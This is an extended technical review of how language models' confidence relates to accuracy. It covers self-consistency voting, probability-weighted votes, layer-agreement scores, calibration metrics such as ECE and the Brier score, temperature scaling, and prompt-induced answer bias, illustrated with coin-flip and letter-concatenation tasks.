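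| Model | Coin, greedy (%) | Coin, vote (%) | Letters, greedy (%) | Letters, vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 72.4 | 73.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 71.4 | 75.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| PaLM 540B | 88.2 | 91.2 | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 99.0 | 99.5 | 70.4 | 73.4 |

A vote among 40 of LaMDA's chains was right on 73.5% of the coin questions. It would have been right more than 99% of the time if each chain had an independent 72.4% chance of being right on every question. Unless the sampled chains were far less accurate than greedy decoding, LaMDA must have reached the wrong answer in most of its chains on about a quarter of the questions. Voting helped much more on GSM8K's maths problems, where it raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

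The number of possible answers also affects voting. On the coin task all wrong chains give the same answer, so the right answer needs more than half the votes. Wrong chains on the letter task can be split among many strings, so the right string might win with 30%. This helps only if the errors are scattered, and newer evidence suggests that reasoning makes them less scattered. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two randomly chosen wrong answers were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. Where the possible answers were unlimited, models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. A large majority is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer in a reasoning model than it would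 be if the errors were independent.

### Weighting the votes by probability

Self-consistency gives every chain one vote. Since we can also read each chain's probability, it seems wasteful to ignore it. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried several ways of weighting the votes with PaLM 540B:

| Weight of each chain | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 74.4 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
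| Length-normalized probability | 74.1 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Full probability | 59.9 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Length-normalized, averaged per answer | 22.1 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

SVAMP is another set of maths problems, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. Length-normalizing gave different chains such similar probabilities that the weights were almost useless. Wang, Wei and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish well between right and wrong solutions.

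Weighting by the full probability did worse than plain voting for two likely reasons. Random sampling already gives probable chains more votes, so multiplying by the probability counts it twice. Full probabilities also depend heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.85, a chain gets about 26 times the weight of one that is 20 tokens longer, so a few short chains can decide the outcome. The method in the last row of the table ignores the vote count, so an answer that appears once with a score of 0.86 would beat one that appears 30 times with an average score of 0.85.

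Weighting each chain by the probability of its final answer alone looks more promising, because it leaves out the wording of the chain. But when the model is nearly certain of the final answer in almost every chain, the weights are nearly equal. Suppose 21 of 40 chains end in "yes" and 19 in "no". For "no" to win the weighted vote, its chains would need an average weight at least 10.5% higher than those for "yes". If all the weights lie between 0.95 and 1, the difference can't exceed 5.3%, so "yes" still wins.

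Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, tested margin weighting on coin flips. They also tried another weight, the agreement between the model's layers. They sampled 40 chains per question:

| Model | Greedy (%) | Plain vote (%) | Weighted by margin (%) | Weighted by layer agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71.2 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
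| Llama-2-13B | 78.9 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

Each answer was correct for half the questions, and the researchers adjusted the predictions to the same even split before scoring them. The adjustment can raise the score of a model that leans towards one answer, so these figures aren't comparable with the other coin results.

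Margin weighting added 0 to 0.8 points to the plain vote's accuracy. Layer agreement added up to 3 points, though Llama-2-7B's gain of 1.6 points is about eight questions in 500. A different prompt had a much larger effect. When Xie and colleagues had Llama-2-7B break each question into smaller ones, the plain vote's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 89.2%.

### How to read a layer's prediction

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, represents each position in the text as a vector, a long list of numbers. It updates the vector in a series of layers, of which Llama-2-7B has 32. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the vector into logits, and the softmax turns those into the usual next-token probabilities. The vector has the same length throughout, so we can apply the unembedding to an earlier layer as well. This technique is called the logit lens:

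$$p^{\ell}(\text{next token} \mid x)=\text{softmax}\left(\text{Unembed}(h^{\ell})\right)$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the vector at the last position of the text after layer $\ell$. Xie and colleagues put every question in true-or-false form and took the likelier of the two answers as the layer's prediction, $\hat y^{\ell}$. Their score is the share of earlier layers whose prediction matches that of the last layer, $L$:

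$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{\ell}=\hat y^{L}\}$$

If 24 of the 31 earlier layers in Llama-2-7B predict the final answer, the score is 0.77.

The raw predictions of earlier layers can be badly skewed toward one answer. On a set of logic problems, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" more than 90% of the probability regardless of the question. Xie and colleagues therefore balanced each layer's predictions between the two answers before counting them. This requires a set of questions, not just one, and a rough estimate of how often each answer is right.

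The final answer's probability tends to be high after any chain, but layer agreement was lower for wrong chains than for right ones. It was also lower with chains than without them. In one logic problem, agreement was 0.875 for a correct chain and 0.656 for a chain that relied on an invented premise. Xie and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from each layer's vectors. Near the end of a chain, classifiers using the middle layers were more accurate than those using later layers, which suggests that the model loses some useful information before it answers. The middle layers attended most to the question and the reasoning steps, while the later layers had the most influence on the output.

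Some layers are more useful than others. When Xie and colleagues learned a separate weight for each layer from 500 labeled coin questions, Llama-2-13B reached 86.2%. Weights learned on the logic problems worked just as well on coins, at 86.4%, so they were not specific to the coin task. Learning the weights requires correct answers for training, unlike plain voting and margin weighting.

### Later attempts to combine votes and probabilities

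Several studies since 2025 have looked for weights that improve on plain voting. *Confidence-informed self-consistency*, the method in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), puts the choice between votes and confidence on a single scale. Each chain $i$ gets a confidence score $c_i$, and its vote has the weight

$$\tilde c_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

At a very high temperature $T$, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to plain voting. At a very low temperature, it returns the most confident chain's answer. The method is meant to reduce the number of samples needed. A model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 votes to reach 90% accuracy, assuming the votes are independent.

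Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, divide the error of a confidence estimate into two parts. If $p$ is the answer probability over all chains and $n$ the number of sampled chains, the expected squared error of the vote share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\left(p-\mathbb{1}[\text{answer is right}]\right)^2$$

The first term comes from the limited sample and shrinks as $n$ grows. The second comes from the model and stays the same however many chains we draw. For a wrong answer with $p=0.8$, the first term falls from 0.032 at five chains to 0.0016 at 100, while the second stays at 0.64.

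Their method reduces the first term. It adds up the full probabilities of the chains that reach each answer, counting each chain once to avoid the double counting in the 2022 experiment. It also discards low-probability chains. In theory, the error then falls exponentially with the number of samples, but the rate depends on how many chains lead to the answer. If 1,000 equally likely chains share a total probability of 0.8, then 64 samples cover only about 5% of that total. Short coin chains in a fixed format would suit the method better than long, varied ones.

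On four sets of maths problems, the method matched the best result of plain voting with 50% to 71% fewer samples. With InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 26.1%. With DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, the gain was at most 0.6 percentage points, and under 0.1 on two of the sets.

How a confidence score is used can matter more than which score is used. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* compared methods on the same 256 chains per question. Using a score called self-certainty to weight the chains' votes by rank gave 79.6% accuracy, while using it to choose the highest-scoring chain gave 73.9%. Votes from many chains can outweigh one that is confidently wrong, but choosing the most confident chain can select the wrong one, as it did in Wang and Zhou's coin examples.

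In the broadest test, Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, benchmark and model, and none beat plain majority voting after statistical correction. Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. On a yes/no task, where exactly one of two differing votes must be right, that would be a gain of about 0.2 percentage points. These results and the small gains that Xie and colleagues found are a good reason to start with a plain count on the coin task and to use weights only if they help on separate test questions.

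Sampling more chains, or weighting them by final probability, can't fix a wrong majority when every chain ends with near-certainty. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) instead cuts each chain partway, has the model rewrite the rest several times, and gives more weight to answers that recur. Suppose 45% of chains give the right coin answer, which recurs 90% of the time, and 55% give the wrong answer, which recurs 60% of the time. Weighting the votes by these rates gives the right answer 0.405 and the wrong one 0.33, so the right answer wins. This works only if right answers are more stable than wrong ones. If the model misreads a name before the cut, the new endings will repeat the mistake, and the wrong answer will look stable too.

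### The answer token as a measure of confidence

These results suggest that the probability of the answer token may be a poor measure of a model's doubt. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. They were training models to give lower-entropy responses, without correct answers, and wanted to know which tokens to use. On three datasets, they measured how strongly accuracy correlated with confidence over different sets of tokens, including the first part of the response, the last part, random tokens and the final answer.

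Confidence in the last part of the response correlated most strongly with accuracy, much more so than confidence in the first part. Confidence in the final answer's tokens alone correlated weakly, which Prabhudesai and colleagues found counterintuitive. The weak correlation makes sense if the answer tokens only copy a conclusion from a few tokens earlier. In a coin chain, the last part would include those earlier tokens, "odd" and "tails", as well as the answer.

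An experiment by Welch and colleagues shows how quickly the probability of a restated answer can approach 1. They asked a model to reason about an image and answer, then to repeat this several times with all the earlier text in its context. In the first round, the answer's log-probability was clearly below zero. After one more round it was close to zero, meaning a probability near 1, although the model had received no new information about the image. They add that a chain can have this effect without containing the exact answer, as long as it clearly leads to one.

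High confidence after reasoning is a problem if it is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning made models more confident in their answers, especially wrong ones. Althoubi found that, in one model, a higher answer log-probability went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A confidence threshold chosen on direct answers can therefore fail, or even favor wrong answers, when the model writes a chain first.

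### Confidence before and after reasoning

Even a perfect measure of confidence should give different values before and after a chain, because the two values answer different questions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define them in terms of whether the answer is correct, written $c=1$:

$$p_{\text{before}}=P(c=1 \mid x) \qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(c=1 \mid x,r,\hat y)$$

Confidence before reasoning is about how likely the model is to solve the problem, whichever chain it writes. This is the answer probability over all chains for the correct answer. Confidence after reasoning is about whether the answer $\hat y$ at the end of chain $r$ is right. This differs from $P(\hat y \mid x,r)$, the probability that the model writes $\hat y$ after that chain. On a coin question, anyone who checks the chain carefully can determine whether the answer is right, so the ideal $p_{\text{after}}$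 is 1 or 0.

Finlay and colleagues trained models to state both values as numbers in their replies, so they did not use token probabilities. The target for confidence over all chains was the share of sampled chains that reached the right answer. The target for confidence after one chain was 1 if that chain's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the example with five chains, if "no" is correct, the first target is 0.8 for every chain, and the second is 1 for the four chains ending in "no" and 0 for the one ending in "yes".

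On held-out maths problems, the average gap between the second number and accuracy was 0.028 for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.059 for the best method in which the model gave a single number. The researchers also swapped the targets to test whether the choice mattered. On the maths problems, the swap reduced the smaller model's gap slightly, to 0.024, but raised the gap for a 30-billion-parameter model from 0.022 to 0.087. On three sets of questions unlike the training data, the original targets gave a smaller gap for both models.

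The trained models also changed their confidence in the right direction. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's stated confidence rose after reasoning by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are small, but they differ in direction, whereas the answer-token probabilities that Welch and colleagues measured rose after reasoning in both cases.

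## What calibration means and when models have it

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y=Y \mid \hat P=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the right answer and $\hat P$ is the model's confidence. The definition applies to a set of questions, not to a single answer. If the model answers one coin question with a confidence of 0.8, whether that answer is right or wrong doesn't show whether 0.8 was accurate.

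A model's measured calibration can depend on which questions it is asked. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.75 to every answer on the coin task, and is always right when the question involves four people but right only half the time when it involves fifty. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is underconfident on the short questions and overconfident on the long ones. A study of the coin task should therefore report calibration separately for each number of people.

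### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model can be calibrated without being accurate, and its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated. Here are three invented models on a balanced set of coin questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, always with confidence 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
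| Always right, always with confidence 0.6 | 100% | 0.40 | undefined |
| Guesses, with 0.99 when right and 0.89 when wrong | 50% | 0.45 | 1 |

The model that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The model that is always right at 0.6 is underconfident, and a user who rejected every answer below 0.7 would reject all of its correct answers. AUC is undefined for this model because it compares right answers with wrong ones, and the model has no wrong answers. The last model is badly overconfident, but a user who accepted only answers above 0.9 would get only right ones.

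Some papers use "calibration" to mean discrimination. Xie and colleagues, who tested layer agreement on coin flips, require only that a higher score go with a higher chance of being right, which would still be true if every score were halved. They also plot accuracy against layer agreement, but the plot averages over all their models and datasets, so it doesn't show how well calibrated any model was on coin flips. Yang and colleagues didn't measure calibration on either task. The evidence on calibration below comes from exam questions, trivia and maths problems, so applying it to coins and letters is an inference.

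### Measuring calibration

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie below it and an underconfident model's lie above it.

The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

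$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins and $n$ answers, and bin $B_m$ contains $|B_m|$ of them. Suppose a model answers 100 coin questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with 0.65:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
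| 0.65 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is 0.07, even though the average confidence (0.83) is close to the overall accuracy (0.84). The model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, so the two errors nearly cancel in the averages.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

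$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The example model scores 0.1345, of which 0.0055 comes from the squared calibration gaps. The other 0.129 would remain even if the model gave confidences of 0.90 and 0.75 instead of 0.95 and 0.65, because each group contains both right and wrong answers. A model with the same answers and a constant confidence of 0.84 would score 0.1344. The example model has some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones (its AUC is 0.63), but its poor calibration cancels the benefit.

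The Brier score also ranks the earlier cases more sensibly than calibration error alone, which would reverse their order. The model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25, and the one that is always right at 0.6 scores 0.16, where lower is better.

### How many answers an estimate needs

Chance could account for much of the 0.07 calibration error in the example. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, its accuracy on 60 answers at 0.95 confidence would typically differ from 0.95 by about 0.02, and its accuracy on 40 answers at 0.65 would typically differ from 0.65 by about 0.06. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. On average, a perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of about 0.04 on these 100 questions.

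We can work out the same figure for other sample sizes. If a perfectly calibrated model's answers are spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1, chance alone produces an average error of roughly $0.7/\sqrt n$:

| Answers | Calibration error from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.03 |
| 1,250 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 |

A hundred answers are enough to detect severe overconfidence, but detecting a calibration error of a few hundredths takes more than a thousand answers for each prompt and each number of people. This is practical for the coin and letter tasks because a program can write the questions.

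*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect of sample size by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from WinoBias, a dataset of 771 items. With 50 items, the calibration error averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038. With 500 items, it averaged 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The second standard deviation is too small because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items overlap heavily.

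The number of bins also matters. More bins give more detail, but *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) warns that with a small sample they leave too few answers in each. In wide bins, overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a confidence interval for a squared version of the error, and an estimate of it that chance does not inflate when the model is perfectly calibrated. A simpler check is to simulate right and wrong answers from the model's own confidence scores and see how large an error appears by chance.

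### Why predicting text should calibrate a model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, not to give calibrated answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why it can be calibrated anyway in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Their confidence score is the share of sampled replies that give the most frequent answer, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. For a coin question answered directly, this is the total probability of the more likely answer. If the model reasons first, it is the probability of the more likely answer averaged over all the reasoning chains the model could produce.

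The argument starts from the training loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose that whenever a model gives its top answer 0.7 on a yes/no question, that answer is right only 60% of the time. If the model gave the top answer a probability $q$ instead, its average loss on these questions would be

$$L(q)=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.696 at $q=0.7$ and 0.673 at $q=0.6$, so lowering the confidence to match the accuracy would reduce it. The model could do this by multiplying the probability of every reply that gives the top answer by the same factor $e^{\tau}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 takes $\tau=-0.44$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with $\tau$ depending only on the confidence, would lower its loss.

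The next part is the assumption that training has already made any such adjustment that the network could easily learn. This seems plausible because it only requires the model to have no easy improvement left, not to be the best possible predictor. There is a proof of a weaker version.

It remains to say which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely at the end of a sentence, it has to change the probabilities of earlier tokens too. Let $g_i$ be the probability that the reply will end in the top answer, given the question and the first $i$ tokens. The adjusted next-token probability is proportional to

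$$p(z_i \mid x,z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})\,\bigl(1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr)$$

If the network can compute $g_i$ at every point, the adjustment is a simple reweighting of probabilities it already has. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are right.

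A direct coin answer trivially meets this condition because the answer is the first token, so its distribution is the next-token distribution. A base model that can't track the coin should then give "yes" and "no" a probability of about 0.5 each. When the model writes a chain of reasoning first, the first token might be "Ana", and $g_1$ depends on where the reasoning will end. A network that could work that out before writing the chain would have little need for it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibrated answer frequencies after long coin chains. It also assumes that the questions resemble the training text, and puzzles about fifty people and a coin may not.

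The argument for calibration also depends on the prediction loss, which reinforcement learning replaces with a reward. Suppose "yes" is right 70% of the time on questions that a model can't tell apart. The prediction loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives the model 1 point for each right answer, a probability of 0.7 averages 0.58 points and a probability of 1 averages 0.70, so the reward favors certainty. A model trained this way could still be calibrated, but the theory no longer predicts it.

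### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths problems, a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 replies per question at temperature 1, on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and measured calibration with a smoothed calibration error that needs no bins.

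Without chains, nearly all the base models were well calibrated. Small models did about as well as large ones, and short answers about as well as sentences. The instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. These are the errors for the two versions of Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2:

| Reply | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.017 | 0.947 |
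| Sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Chain | 0.203 | 0.126 |

An overconfidence error of 0.947 is possible only if the model is almost certain and almost always wrong. Qwen models sometimes wrote out a chain of reasoning even when the prompt asked for a short answer. The researchers excluded those replies, so this figure covers only the questions the model answered immediately.

Comparing versions of one model gives better evidence of how the kind of training affects calibration. The researchers tested the base model Mistral-7B, a second version further trained to predict example replies, and that second version after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred replies over rejected ones. The second version stayed fairly well calibrated, as the theory predicts for training on prediction loss, but calibration became much worse after the preference training.

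Chains of thought made the base models underconfident on maths. Their most frequent answer to a GSM8K question was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 replies. This matches the earlier example of a model that has 0.6 confidence in its answers and is always right. Instruction-tuned models using chains of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

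The coin task could produce the same underconfidence. With a 5% error rate at each of ten steps, the earlier formula gives a single chain a 67% chance of reaching the right answer. A vote among 50 independent chains would then be right about 99% of the time, so its confidence of 0.67 would be far too low.

To test the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone, for all three reply styles. The add-ons predicted poorly for the models answering with chains of thought and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and these cases also had the larger calibration errors. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation among 15 points on one dataset, and chains of thought differ from short answers in other ways.

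The theory also suggests why image classifiers have often been overconfident while base language models are not. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-100 image set and found that late in training its error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on test images rose. Developers of classifiers often accept the higher loss because they care about accuracy, whereas language model developers usually stop training before the test loss rises.

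### What later training does to token probabilities

Answer frequencies take many samples. For multiple-choice questions, it is cheaper to read the probabilities of the letters A to D, which also resemble "yes" and "no" on the coin task in that a single token carries the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this for the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They tested the tuned versions with and without the chat template, to find out whether the training or the chat format caused the miscalibration:

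| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error by 0.13 and the template raised it by another 0.03, so tuning caused most of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. With the template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.42, the same error it would have if it gave every chosen answer a probability of 1.

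The template also had an effect when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model an answer and asked whether it was true. The probability of "true" was 0.158 higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. Anyone who asks a model to check a coin answer should therefore record whose turn contained it.

Müller and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of confidence scores as well as the calibration error. They recorded the probabilities that up to 20 models gave to the answer letters on 25,316 multiple-choice questions, ranging from school maths to graduate-level science. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question.

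They call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. A model that gives 0.9 when it is right 80% of the time and 0.7 when it is right 60% of the time is overconfident, but its scores still help a user choose which answers to check. The scores can't help with that choice if the model gives 0.9999 to every answer.

Calibration error can be low even when a model's probabilities are polarized, provided its accuracy is high. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B with chains got 98.7% of long coin problems right. If it gave every final answer a probability of 1, its calibration error would be only 0.013, but the probabilities would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A reliability diagram that also shows the number of answers in each bin would reveal the polarization.

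The reasoning models in the study differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities became concentrated, as in instruction-tuned models. Qwen3 and two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 discussed several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. These models were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the split, but each group contains only a few models, and their developers have not published enough detail to test the idea.

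The result for Magistral needs extra caution because the probabilities describe what it does after an interrupted chain of reasoning. Its chains rarely ended within the 4,096-token limit, so the researchers cut them off and added a sentence telling it to respond with a single label. The result for Qwen3 may not hold in other settings. In Welch and colleagues' study of questions about images, a Qwen3 reasoning model's answer probabilities hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

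### Two results on answer frequencies after chains

Müller and colleagues also tested confidence in long written answers, using 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and gave each response an answer consistency score, the share of the other responses that agreed with it. They conclude that this score is well calibrated even after long reasoning. This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that answer frequencies are no longer calibrated after chain-of-thought reasoning, but three differences between the studies could explain much of the disagreement.

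The two studies tested different models. Nakkiran's results show underconfidence most clearly in base models using chain-of-thought. Müller and colleagues left that combination out of this experiment because base models handled the long-form tasks poorly.

Müller and colleagues also judged calibration differently. They report calibration error, but their main comparison uses the correlation between each bin's score and its accuracy. This correlation can be high even when the scores don't match the accuracies. It would be perfect, for example, if accuracy rose steadily from 80% at a score of 0.1 to 98% at a score of 1.

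Finally, one study scored every response and the other scored only the most frequent answer. Suppose each chain on a set of coin questions has an independent 60% chance of being right. With 50 chains per question, the majority answer would be right about 92% of the time but have an average share of only 0.60, so the model would look badly underconfident. If we instead take ten chains per question and score each one by how many of the ten gave its answer, we get:

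| Chains out of ten with the same answer | Share of such chains that are right |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 69% |
| 7 | 84% |
| 8 | 92% |

Accuracy now rises with agreement and stays fairly close to it for most chains, so the same model looks reasonably calibrated by this method but badly calibrated by the other. The table also shows that agreement and accuracy can be strongly correlated even when every question is equally hard.

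For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked for a separate true-or-false judgment on each of the four options. Three of the four are false, so a model can make many correct, unanimous judgments by rejecting implausible options, whereas the coin task has no options that are so easy to reject.

Both results can therefore be true. Agreement among chains is a good way to tell more reliable responses from less reliable ones, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that the majority answer is right unless we first compare it with actual accuracy on similar questions.

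### Temperature scaling and its limits

If a model's scores are too high but still informative, we can correct them without retraining it. The usual method is temperature scaling. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as dividing the logits by a single number $T$, as in sampling, but choosing the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss or calibration error on questions with known answers. This changes the reported probabilities but not the text.

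Suppose a model gives 0.95 to every coin answer and is right 80% of the time. Calibrating it means lowering the odds from 19 to 4, which takes a temperature of $T=\ln 19/\ln 4=2.12$. Accuracy stays the same, and because there are only two possible answers, the ranking of questions by confidence and the AUC also stay the same.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that this one number was often the most effective correction for image and text classifiers. It works best when a model is overconfident throughout. In the worked example, the answers at 0.95 were overconfident and those at 0.65 were underconfident. A $T$ of 1.34 corrects the first group but lowers the second group's confidence to 0.61, even further below its accuracy. A $T$ of 0.56 corrects the second group but raises the first group's confidence to 0.99. Either way, the total calibration error falls only from 0.07 to about 0.055.

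Platt scaling, an older method, replaces $z$, the logarithm of the odds of the chosen answer, with $az+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are adjustable. Setting $a=0.47$ and $b=0.81$ would correct both groups in the example exactly. But two adjustable numbers can always fit two groups, so we would need new questions to find out whether the correction works beyond the example.

Temperature scaling also can't lower the probability of the more likely of two answers below 0.5. If a model gets only 30% of a set of coin questions right, perhaps because it consistently misunderstands the wording, its confidence stays too high at every temperature.

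Polarized scores are harder to correct. If the logits for "yes" and "no" differ by 20 on every question, the more likely answer always has a probability of almost 1. When 80% of the answers are right, a temperature $T$ of 14.4 turns every score into 0.80 and brings the calibration error to zero, but the model then gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers. Müller and colleagues argue that when the gaps between logits are this large, the small differences among them are mostly noise, so a high temperature recovers nothing useful.

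A correction may also fail on questions unlike those used to choose it. In the earlier coin-chain example, the model makes an error on 5% of steps and gives its final answer a probability of 0.99. At four steps, 83% of the answers are right, and a $T$ of 2.9 lowers the confidence to 0.83. At twenty steps, the same $T$ still gives 0.83, but only 56% of the answers are right.

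## What shifts the probabilities besides the reasoning

Temperature scaling can't correct a model that gives "yes" too much probability on every coin question, because it never changes which answer is most probable. Token probabilities also depend on how many ways there are to word an answer, how common the answer is as text, and how the model interprets the question. All of these can change the probabilities without changing how well the model tracks the coin or joins the letters.

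### A preference for one answer

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that a prompt can easily create such a preference in GPT-3. One task was to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" after a few solved examples. When three "Positive" examples came before one "Negative", the 2.7-billion-parameter version answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half the test reviews were positive. With another prompt of two examples, swapping their order cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

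Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to GPT-3 favoring answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. These biases usually shifted the probabilities towards the same answer by a similar amount on every question. With one review prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" so much extra probability that the best cutoff for calling a review positive was 0.68 instead of 0.5. With that cutoff, its accuracy would have been 94%.

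The standard coin prompt could have the same problem. *Code Prompting* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used eight worked coin examples in the style of Wei and colleagues. Four of the answers are "yes" and four are "no", but the last two are "yes". Moving those two examples to the front would make the prompt end in "no", and comparing the two versions would show how much the order matters. Reversing the whole list wouldn't help, because the first two answers are also "yes".

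Models can also prefer one answer when the prompt contains no examples. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. As a baseline, they chose whichever answer the model gave a higher probability without seeing the question. This scored 62.2% for two sizes and 37.8% for the other two, so each size gave the same answer to every question, "yes" for one pair and "no" for the other. The smallest model scored higher without the question (62.2%) than with it (58.5%). A coin test needs equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, or a preference for one of them can raise a model's score.

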